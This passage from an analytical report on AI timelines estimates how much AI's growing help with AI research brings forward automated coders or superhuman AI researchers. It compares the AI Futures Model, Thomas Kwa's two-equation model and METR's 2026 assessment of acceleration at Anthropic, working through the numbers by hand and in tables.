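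This calculation gives a date but not the number of years AI's help saves. The five-month doubling time already includes some of AI's help with the research that makes it better at coding, and nobody has observed how fast uplift would have grown without that help. The table shows how the number of years saved depends on AI's share of the current pace, assuming that AI's effect stays constant and that each doubling would take proportionally longer without it.

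| How much AI speeds up overall progress | Doubling time with no AI help | Wait with no AI help | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 months | 21 months | none |
| 1.2 times | 6 months | 25 months | 4 months |
| 1.7 times | 8.5 months | 36 months | 15 months |

The forecast date is May 2028 in every row. A steady trend could also continue whether AI's help stays at its present level or grows just enough to offset slower growth in chips and staff. Growth in AI's help would save no time in the first case and a good deal in the second, but the uplift would follow the same line in both.

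The full model handles this better because it simulates the causes of the trend. Changes in AI's help, human staff and compute each alter the growth of effective compute. The growth of uplift minus one looks roughly exponential until AI gets close to automating all coding, when the doublings become faster.

Comparing events with the *AI 2027* scenario has the same limitation. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. If that pace continued, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. But the scenario already includes acceleration from automated AI research, so stretching its calendar by a third assumes that this acceleration will also happen, but later than in the scenario.

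### The November update

The forecasters revised their dates again on 10 November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's estimates that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

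A speed-up of 1.7 would also put AI's help five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In December 2025 the forecasters lowered their estimate of early help from AI, which was the largest reason their dates moved later. If METR is right, they probably lowered it too much.

The forecasters aligned the model with METR's estimates by keeping only the simulations in which AI's help reaches 1.7 by November 2026. In these, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. They also tried a simpler method, which extends the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line and assumes automation causes no further acceleration. It gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the inputs.

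The two methods differ by five to seven months, which is the closest thing to a comparison with and without feedback that the forecasters have published for this model. This difference probably overstates how much time further automation would save. The selected simulations usually start with better research taste, equal in the median case to that of a typical researcher in September 2026, so they have less progress left to make. February is also the more extreme of the model's results. The dates became later when the forecasters also required a value of only 1.2 for AI's help in May 2026, because AI's abilities grow more slowly in the simulations that fit both figures.

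The straight-line method also assumes that AI keeps giving all the help it gives today. July and September 2027 were about eight and ten months away when the update appeared. Without AI's help, progress would be 1.7 times slower and the same work would take about 14 or 17 months, so the superhuman AI researcher would arrive between the start of 2028 and that spring. Measured from those later dates, the saving is 11 to 14 months, roughly double the saving from further help alone.

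Other extrapolations in the update give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The latest date comes from extrapolating the uplift that researchers report for their own work.

These results depend on how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI caused. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Counting this extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. If progress has doubled in speed, AI would then account for a factor of about 1.4 at most, rather than 1.7. Extra chips that the company would have bought anyway belong in the feedback-off run as well, but any it bought only because AI had made its researchers faster are part of AI's effect.

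Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster AI research is little evidence of when such AI will arrive, because it might first need data from other fields that is slow to collect. If so, automating AI research would bring that date forward by less than the model implies, since faster work on algorithms would not speed up data collection.

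## A short model by Thomas Kwa of METR

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa reduced the AI Futures Model to two equations, cutting the number of parameters from 33 to eight. Building and writing up the smaller model took about 15 hours, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa didn't publish a run with the feedback switched off, but the model is small enough to work one out by hand.

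The model's endpoint is AI that can do 99% of the tasks in AI research. It has no date for 100% because the automated share of tasks approaches 100% without reaching it. The model also treats coding and research taste as a single skill and leaves out the wider economy.

### The two equations

The first equation describes how fast algorithms improve, and the second how much of the research AI can do:

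dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

The table defines the symbols and gives Kwa's inputs, which he calls educated guesses. They come from other timelines models and from asking around.

| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's input | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 | – |
| C | Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 | – |
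| L | Human research labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year | – |
| f | Share of research tasks automated | 25–50% in January 2026 | 37.5% |
| α | Returns to labour | α/(α+ζ) is 0.12–0.35 | 0.21 |
| ζ | Returns to compute | α+ζ is 0.8–1 | 0.69 |
| β | How quickly improvements get harder to find | 0.3–1 | 0.65 |
| v | How quickly automation rises with effective compute | 1/v is 1.5–4.2 | 1/v = 2.85 |
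| E | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 | – |

Fivefold growth a year means that software efficiency doubles about every five months, slightly slower than the 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues use.

The feedback enters the model through the term L / (1 − f). People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so the labour on each of those tasks rises, as in Amdahl's law. Kwa assumes that AI does its own tasks fast enough that they never delay the rest. The exponent α then reduces the gain to account for scarce experiment compute and duplicated work.

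In the second equation, C × S is effective compute. Multiplying it by e^(1/v) raises AI's share of tasks from 50% to 73%, and multiplying it by the same factor again raises the share to 88%. This factor is about 17 at the midpoint of Kwa's range for v, and 4.5 or 67 at the ends.

### Kwa's dates

Kwa ran the model many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges. METR's note gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in its introduction and as mid-2032 further down. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

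He also varied each input in turn while drawing the others at random. The date depended most on β, the strength of diminishing returns, and v, the speed of automation. Even so, the median date was in 2034 when β was 0.9, and it passed 2036 only when 1/v was above 3.6. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

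Labour's share of research, α/(α+ζ), made little difference to the date, even though AI's help enters the model only through labour. Kwa attributes this to labour and compute both growing quickly, which makes progress fast whichever matters more. The share makes a much larger difference to the number of years saved, as the runs below show.

### A run without further help from AI

The following illustration is this report's own calculation, not Kwa's. It compares two runs of the model at the midpoint values. In the first, automation raises the labour on each remaining task, as Kwa intended. In the second, AI's abilities still grow but its help with research stays at the January 2026 level, so f in the labour term remains 37.5%.

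In both runs, effective compute has to grow by the same factor to get from 37.5% automation to 99%. At 37.5%, AI can do 0.6 tasks for every task it can't do. At 99%, it can do 99, which is 165 times as many. The natural logarithm of 165 is 5.11, and multiplying it by 2.85 gives 14.55. Effective compute therefore has to grow by a factor of e^14.55, or about two million, which is 6.32 orders of magnitude.

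The run without further help has a simple solution. With S, L and C all set to 1 in January 2026, the first equation becomes

S^β = 1 + β × ln 5 × (the sum over time of L^α × C^ζ)

By January 2030, for example, the sum has reached 27.2, so S^0.65 is 29.4 and software is about 180 times as efficient as in January 2026. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year for three years and then doubles during 2029, it has grown 35-fold by then. Effective compute has therefore grown about 6,400-fold, or 3.81 orders of magnitude.

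In the run with feedback, each term in the sum is larger by a factor of (0.625 / (1 − f))^α. This factor depends on f, which depends on S, so the calculation has to advance in small steps. The table uses steps of half a year.

| January | Tasks automated, with feedback | Boost to research from further automation | Distance covered with feedback | Distance covered without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 37.5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
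| 2028 | 77% | 1.2 | 2.12 | 2.05 |
| 2030 | 94% | 1.6 | 4.03 | 3.81 |
| 2032 | 98% | 2.1 | 5.55 | 5.18 |
| 2033 | just under 99% | 2.4 | 6.26 | 5.82 |

(The distances are in orders of magnitude of effective compute.)

If further automation speeds up AI research, AI can do 99% of research tasks in February 2033, a few months after Kwa's median. If AI's help instead stays at its January 2026 level, the date is October 2033. Further automation therefore brings the date forward by about nine months, out of nearly eight years. The difference would be about ten months if the help AI already gave in January 2026 were removed too.

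The choice of 99% also affects the result. AI reaches 95% in April 2030 with feedback and in August 2030 without it, a difference of only four months. The last four percentage points take almost three more years and account for more than half of the nine-month difference.

### Why automation saves so little

In Kwa's model, most of the acceleration in research would happen without further automation. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation multiplies the labour on each remaining task by 62, but at an exponent of 0.21 this multiplies the pace of research by only 2.4. Over the same seven years, compute grows about 280-fold, which multiplies the pace by 49 at an exponent of 0.69. Growth in human staff adds another factor of 1.7.

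A reader of Kwa's note ran the model with software efficiency held at its 2026 level, so that only compute grew. The model still reached 99% automation by 2045.

Diminishing returns limit the saving too. A permanent 2.4-fold boost to research eventually makes software 3.8 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, but no more. Near the end of the run, human-driven research would take about 21 months to make up that difference. The date of 99% automation moves forward by less than that, because AI in this model speeds up only software. Training runs are smaller at an earlier date, so software has to compensate. Even if AI had provided the whole 2.4-fold boost from January 2026 onward, it would have saved only about 11 months.

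### Inputs that move the saving

The next table shows the same pair of runs with one assumption changed each time. These are also illustrations calculated for this report. In all of them, software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year.

| Change from the midpoints | 99% with feedback | 99% without further help | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | February 2033 | October 2033 | 9 |
| Labour exponent 0.315, compute exponent 0.585 | December 2032 | February 2034 | 14 |
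| Labour exponent 0.55, compute exponent 0.45 | March 2032 | April 2034 | 25 |
| β = 0.3 | February 2030 | October 2030 | 8 |
| β = 1 | June 2035 | February 2036 | 8 |
| 1/v = 1.5 | December 2028 | May 2029 | 5 |
| 1/v = 4.2 | February 2038 | January 2039 | 11 |

Varying the strength of diminishing returns, β, moves the date of full automation by more than five years but barely changes how much time partial automation saves. When β is low, AI's help puts software further ahead, but software also improves faster, so the larger lead amounts to about the same number of months. The speed of automation affects the time saved somewhat more, because AI's help has longer to build up when full automation takes longer to arrive.

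Labour's exponent has the opposite pattern. Raising it to 0.315, the top of Kwa's range for labour's share, brings the date with feedback forward by less than two months. It delays the date without further help by four months, because the extra weight on labour is taken from compute, which grows fast. Kwa's sensitivity analysis covered only the date with feedback, so it could not show this delay.

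The row with a labour exponent of 0.55 uses Redwood Research's preferred exponents. Kwa also cites these in a July estimate of how much coding agents help Anthropic's researchers. Redwood Research applies 0.55 to serial uplift, whereas Kwa's α applies to parallel uplift. If serial uplift is the square root of the equivalent parallel uplift, 0.55 corresponds to an α of about 0.28, which is within Kwa's range. The saving would then be roughly a year.

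However, AI's help may not be parallel. The objection to Davidson's parallelisation penalty applies here too, because Kwa's model treats automation as hiring more people even when it lets the same people finish sooner. Automation probably has both effects, since a company whose researchers work faster will also start more projects at once. If so, the saving is more than nine months and could approach two years.

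Recent evidence also suggests that the midpoint run understates how much AI speeds up research. In that run, AI has automated 59% of research tasks by January 2027, which makes research 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimates that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. With a labour exponent of 0.21, AI would need to have automated 92% of the tasks to speed up even research on algorithms by that factor. Either automation is far ahead of the midpoint run, or labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or the inferred speed-up is too high.

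### How conservative the model is

Kwa describes his assumptions as deliberately conservative. One is that AI never automates everything. Each further gain in capability automates a constant fraction of the remaining work, so automation approaches 100% without reaching it. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve levels off above 100%, by default at 105%, a number Kwa considers somewhat arbitrary. The difference probably matters less than it sounds for a forecast of 99% automation, though a curve that levelled off at 105% would cross 99% sooner.

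The other assumption is that plentiful work on automated tasks can't make up for scarce work on the rest. The AI Futures Model allows a little substitution, with ρ at about −2. With that value, unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks would multiply total labour by 1/(1−f) to the power 1.5. In the midpoint run, automation would then multiply total labour by 3.7 instead of 2.4, and would bring full automation forward by about 13 months instead of nine.

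The first version of the note listed a third assumption, that growth in AI's time horizon would not accelerate. METR (2026) removed this assumption when it revised the text a day later. According to the first version, capability in the model could not grow faster than exponentially unless the inputs did too. The revised version says only that growth "happens to be subexponential" because the model does not include research taste and because of the parameter values Kwa chose.

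Of the things Kwa's model leaves out, research taste matters most for the number of years saved. In the AI Futures Model, AI's taste speeds up research even when compute is scarce, whereas in Kwa's model AI helps only through labour, which has a small exponent. Kwa regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that goes into coding, and he ignores superhuman taste. If superhuman taste makes research many times more efficient before 99% of AI research is automated, the model puts that date too late and underestimates how much AI brings it forward.

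Some of Kwa's simplifications have the opposite effect. In his first equation, unlimited labour would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed stock of chips. The AI Futures Model avoids this by making labour and compute slightly harder to substitute for each other. Kwa replied that unlimited labour could in principle do training runs by hand calculation, and that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold during the period in question, too little to affect the results much. Lifland accepted the approximation for Kwa's model but pointed out that the ratio changes far more in the larger AI Futures Model, where AI takes over all the coding. The reader who froze software efficiency also tried stricter limits on substitution, which moved the date later by perhaps two years. They should also reduce the saving, since AI supplies labour and not chips.

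Ideally, Kwa would have tested the model on data from before 2026. He thinks such a test is probably not feasible, because automation is the main effect in the model and AI automated very little research before 2025. He therefore chose the curve for automation based on simplicity and intuition.

### Uplift or time horizons

Kwa built the model partly because he distrusted time horizons as an input. In the AI Futures Model, changing the assumption about whether longer horizons get easier to reach could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle that question. He argued that rough estimates of uplift could narrow the range of dates much more, because they measure AI's help with research more directly.

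Lifland liked the idea of relying more on uplift but doubted that it would narrow the range. He also thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's output.

Kwa defended the use of uplift with a calculation from two points. He assumed that AI's help at the start of 2026 was worth 1.6 times as many workers, the figure the AI Futures Project had published for coding. By Amdahl's law, that means AI had automated 37.5% of tasks. He also assumed that the share a year earlier was at most 20%. At 20%, the ratio of automated to remaining tasks would have risen from 0.25 to 0.6 within a year. Kwa calculated that if the same curve continued, AI would reach 95% automation when its time horizon was about 14 years of human work, whereas Lifland's median requirement for an automated coder was 125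 years. The lower requirement puts automation before about 2045, so Kwa thought even guesses about uplift counted against the latest dates for automation.

The same two points also give a value for v. In Kwa's model, effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year at the start of 2026. Together, that growth and the rise in automation imply that 1/v is about 2.9, almost exactly the midpoint of his range.

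Lifland replied that nobody had much evidence about current uplift, how fast it was growing or whether automation follows this kind of curve. He then corrected the published starting figure from 1.6 to 1.8, because a late change to a parameter had made it out of date. In Kwa's calculation, an uplift of 1.8 means 44% of tasks are automated, which lowers 1/v from 2.9 to 2.2 and brings 99% automation forward by more than two years. Uplift may still be the better input, but at the start of 2026 the guesses were too rough to give a precise date.

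The two disagreed less after talking in person. Both thought that using uplift directly could plausibly be the better method by the end of 2026, though perhaps with different probabilities. By August the AI Futures Project had come to trust uplift most. It now doubts that any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, but still considers time horizons easier to measure than uplift.

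## What 2026 measurements say about the speed-up so far

By the end of 2026, forecasters had several measurements of how much AI helps the people who build it. The numbers range from 1.04 to 12, partly because they measure different things: how fast people write code, how much a researcher gets done, or how fast AI itself improves. Only the last translates directly into a date for full automation.

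### Anthropic's pace of progress

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores, training compute and headcount, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 times or near 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

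The published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the result also depends on models Anthropic hasn't released. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) Including those models makes it hard to argue that scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to their old trend, as one could from public models alone. This matters because a single jump brings full automation forward by a fixed amount, whereas a steeper trend gains more time every year.

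When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4, so a doubling at Anthropic is not yet evidence of a doubling across the industry. METR gives two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure. The benchmarks also favour tasks with checkable answers, and Epoch AI warned in its own study of acceleration that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, found that when progress was easy to verify, AI agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they did much worse when the work needed strategic judgement. Choosing a research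 direction is closer to the second kind of work, so full automation may be approaching more slowly than the index suggests.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because the information could help other developers. METR took no payment for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

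Anthropic's own estimates give METR's conclusion some support. In April the company said AI's contribution fell well short of doubling its overall pace, and its public risk report in August still put the speed-up at less than twofold. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version METR read gave a central estimate only just under 2, although Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

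### How much of the acceleration came from AI

An acceleration as large as the one at Anthropic can have causes other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when AI was doing very little AI research. The change came around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

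METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Most of the evidence for the 80% figure is redacted.

Two simple calculations convert the 80% into a multiplier. If the pace of progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or 1.67. If AI instead supplies 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, it multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or 1.74. Both round to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use.

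METR's public findings rule out training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but not compute for experiments. They therefore don't settle Tadepalli's objection that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once extra research chips are counted separately. If the objection is right, AI contributed a factor of at most 1.4.

AI still contributes mostly by helping people do the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. The doubling comes from AI that is well short of full automation, so it measures the feedback from partial automation.

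### Coding speed

The lowest estimates come from METR's experiments with software developers. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. AI made the developers about 20% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster. In the follow-up that METR (2026) described in February, AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast.

A randomised trial is the best way to isolate the effect of AI, but METR thinks these later figures are too low. Some developers, probably those AI helps most, opted out because they no longer wanted to work without it. Others ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took. The participants were also not researchers at leading AI companies, who have better models and far more compute to run them.

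Surveys give much higher numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic asked its staff by what factor AI increased their output. The geometric mean of the answers was 4, though Kwa gives this figure as the median. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that staff now informally report about 12. METR's survey of engineers and researchers from a wider range of workplaces gave about 2.

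The early-2025 experiment is a good reason to discount all of these answers. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) also criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall risk. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's analysis of the fourfold figure, put the real uplift to research labour at about 1.7. His figure is also a judgement, but he is outside the company and doesn't have to assess his own productivity.

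Epoch AI tried to avoid self-reports by looking at finished work. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to make each of 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

| Quarter | Days with at least 12 hours of unassisted work | Days with at least 24 hours |
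|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 25.1% | 8.2% |

If the estimates are right, some kind of help must explain the last column, because nobody can do 24 hours of unassisted work in a day. Most of the rise came in 2026. The first quarter in the table covers only 101 working days, too few to establish that there was a decline after it.

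These hours are an upper bound on the time AI saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or chosen simpler designs, so nobody would have spent 30 hours writing some of this code by hand. The judges' estimates for a typical change also differ by up to a factor of 2.5. Even in the latest quarter, 75% of days contained less than 12 hours of work. The study is better evidence that AI's help is growing than of how large that help is. It also covers product engineering, which AI may speed up more than research.

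### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the output

Coding is only part of research, so faster coding increases a researcher's total output by less. In a July 2026 note, Kwa estimates the increase in total output, starting from an Anthropic figure. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024.

Let β be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and M the factor by which code output has grown. In the simplest production function, with no AI help on anything except code, a researcher's output grows by

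U = M^β

Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. Output then grows by a factor of √8, which is a serial uplift of about 2.8.

The simplest production function sets the degree of substitution between code and other work at ρ = 0, in the notation used earlier. Kwa shows that other values of ρ hardly change the answer.

| Substitution parameter ρ | Coding speed needed for eight times the code | Share of time spent coding | Researcher output |
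|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 0 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 0.67 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as AI improves. They could then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller increase in coding speed is enough to produce the same amount. The two effects almost cancel when code output has grown about 7.4-fold (e²), which is close to the actual figure, so the estimated overall speed-up depends little on how well code substitutes for other work.

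This is why Kwa prefers code output to coding speed as a measure. Estimates based on coding speed vary much more with ρ.

An eightfold increase in code also limits how low ρ can be. If code were worthless without a matching amount of other work, researchers who started out coding half the time would at most double their code, because they would have no use for more. Kwa thinks it unlikely that coding is more than 23 times as fast or takes up less than 17% of researchers' time, which puts ρ at −1 or above. Davidson's best guess of −0.5 is within this limit. Kwa's February model assumed no substitution, which fits an eightfold increase only if much of the new code is of little use.

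It may well be. The estimate of 2.8 treats each line of code as equally valuable, and Kwa gives several reasons for doubt:

- AI may speed up routine code much more than difficult, high-stakes code. Under Kwa's assumptions about the mix, this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a central value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. Combined with the discount for routine code, this gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.
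- People may write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. At METR, examples include a tool for drawing a project's dependencies and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check.
- Researchers may spend more time coding than is useful, because it has become more fun.

The figure could also be higher. If AI makes the rest of a researcher's work just 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate for the help from coding agents alone is about 2.5.

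Some of his METR colleagues disagree. Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of a single metric. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, useful output has grown only about 2.5-fold, which makes researchers 1.6 times as productive under the square-root rule. Rush also questions who is included in the average, since Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. Kwa replies that verbosity can't explain the recent trend, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and later to 8 times.

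### From researcher output to AI progress

The effect on overall AI progress is smaller still, because experiment compute is limited and some progress comes from larger training runs. With Redwood Research's preferred exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2.8 makes research on algorithms about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). If such research drives two thirds of AI progress, overall progress is about 1.5 times as fast.

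The next table applies the same steps to the other estimates. For sources that measure only coding, the conversion assumes coding takes up half of research time. The figures in the row for METR's assessment are calculated backwards from overall progress, using the factor of 1.7.

| Evidence | Coding speed or output | Researcher output | Research on algorithms | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
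| METR's developer study | 1.04–1.2 | 1.02–1.1 | 1.01–1.05 | 1.01–1.03 |
| Greenblatt's estimate | – | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March | – | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's code output, with Rush's discounts | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's code output, as Kwa uses it | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| METR's assessment, October | – | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff's informal reports, autumn | – | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

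A company can therefore produce eight times as much code while making progress 1.5 times as fast. Some of the remaining disagreement may also reflect real change during the year. Code output more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so an estimate of 1.2 from the spring is compatible with one of 1.7 from October.

In the survey rows, the answers count as serial uplift. If staff who answered "4" meant parallel uplift, the serial equivalent is about 2, and overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast.

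Cotra makes the reverse calculation with different assumptions. To double overall progress through software alone, research on algorithms would have to go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the uplift to labour has to be the square of this number, or between 4 and 9. Several months of faster research have also used up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the uplift needed today might be about 10. That is close to the 12 that staff report, but neither number strongly confirms the other, because the staff figure is an informal self-assessment and Cotra's depends heavily on how much researchers need experiment compute.

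Whether compute will limit further gains is still open. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour roughly doubled the pace without faster growth in compute, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, on which more labour would barely have helped. He still considers it plausible that compute becomes the limit a little later. His argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, because the speed-up would then not have come from labour alone.

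### What a doubled pace does to the date

If full automation was six years away at the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, it is three years away at today's doubled pace.

AI accounts for only part of those three years. If the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the earlier one, the same progress would take five years without AI, so AI saves two years and other causes save one. If full automation was only two years away at the earlier pace, it is now one year away, and AI accounts for eight of the twelve months saved.

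The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the time AI has already saved at Anthropic. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the company made as much progress as it would have made in about two years at the old pace. Without AI, that progress would have taken about 20 months, so AI saved at most eight months. The actual saving is probably smaller, because AI helped less at the start of that period. With Tadepalli's factor of 1.4, the maximum saving falls to about five months.

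These calculations assume that the doubled pace lasts. The lead from a fixed uplift stops growing because ideas get harder to find, so AI's help has to keep increasing to hold the pace at double. So far it has been increasing quickly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the pace more than doubles, full automation arrives sooner than calculated.

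Progress on benchmarks may also differ in pace from progress towards full automation. Suppose AI is now improving twice as fast as before at well-specified tasks, but only 1.4 times as fast at research judgement. If judgement is the last ability AI needs for full automation, six years of progress at the old pace would take a little over four years, rather than the three implied by the well-specified tasks.

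### What the models assumed for 2026

Most of the models predicted a smaller speed-up in progress from AI by now than METR's estimate implies. GATE doesn't include any direct speed-up of research from AI. In the central scenario of the 2025 re-run of Davidson's model, the pace of progress barely changes before 2028. At the midpoint of Kwa's inputs, AI makes research on algorithms about 1.2 times as fast by January 2027, which would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. Even the most aggressive August version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November.

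The April 2025 model is easier to reconcile with METR's figure, because its multiplier climbs towards 8.5 before the superhuman coder arrives. If compute grows at its 2024 pace, the algorithmic multiplier must be 2.4 for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. The multiplier reaches that value about 60% of the way to the superhuman coder under the formula that Lifland and Jurkovic intended, and less than 40% of the way there under the formula they coded.

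Individual forecasters were surprised as well. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz thought anyone following the companies' own statements should have expected more. Greenblatt's range matches his estimate of 1.7 for research labour, which converts to about 1.2 for overall progress.

The models look less pessimistic when compared with figures for the whole industry. If progress across all developers is 1.4 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3. That is at the top of Greenblatt's range but still above the midpoint of Kwa's model. But METR's 80% guess was only for Anthropic, and nobody has published a comparable assessment of AI's contribution at the other leading companies.

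## Why the answers range from months to most of a decade

None of the teams behind these models has published directly comparable dates for full automation with and without AI's help. Most of the time savings in the table therefore come from side comparisons, readers who ran the code, or hand calculation.

| Model | Date of inputs | Endpoint | Date with feedback | Date without | Years saved | Share of wait saved | Basis for the date without feedback |
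|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's takeoff model | 2023 | All cognitive tasks | 2044 | 2050 | 6 | 22% | Inferred from the comparison with Bio Anchors |
| The same, re-run | Late 2024 | All cognitive tasks | About 2028 | About 2030 | 1–2 | 20–40% | Published spreadsheet estimate |
| GATE | March 2025 | All economically useful tasks | 2034 | | | | Missing |
| AI 2027 timelines model, as launched | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | March 2031 or December 2032 | 2.3 or 4 | 38% or 52% | Published by two readers |
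| The same, with two faults corrected | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | May 2030 | March 2031 or December 2032 | 0.8 or 2.5 | 14% or 34% | Inferred |
| AI Futures Model | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 to January 2030 | | | | Missing |
| AI Futures Model | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 | January to April 2028 | 0.9–1.2 | About 80% | Inferred |
| Kwa's model | January 2026 | 99% of AI research tasks | February 2033 | October 2033 | 0.75 | 10% | Calculated from Kwa's equations |

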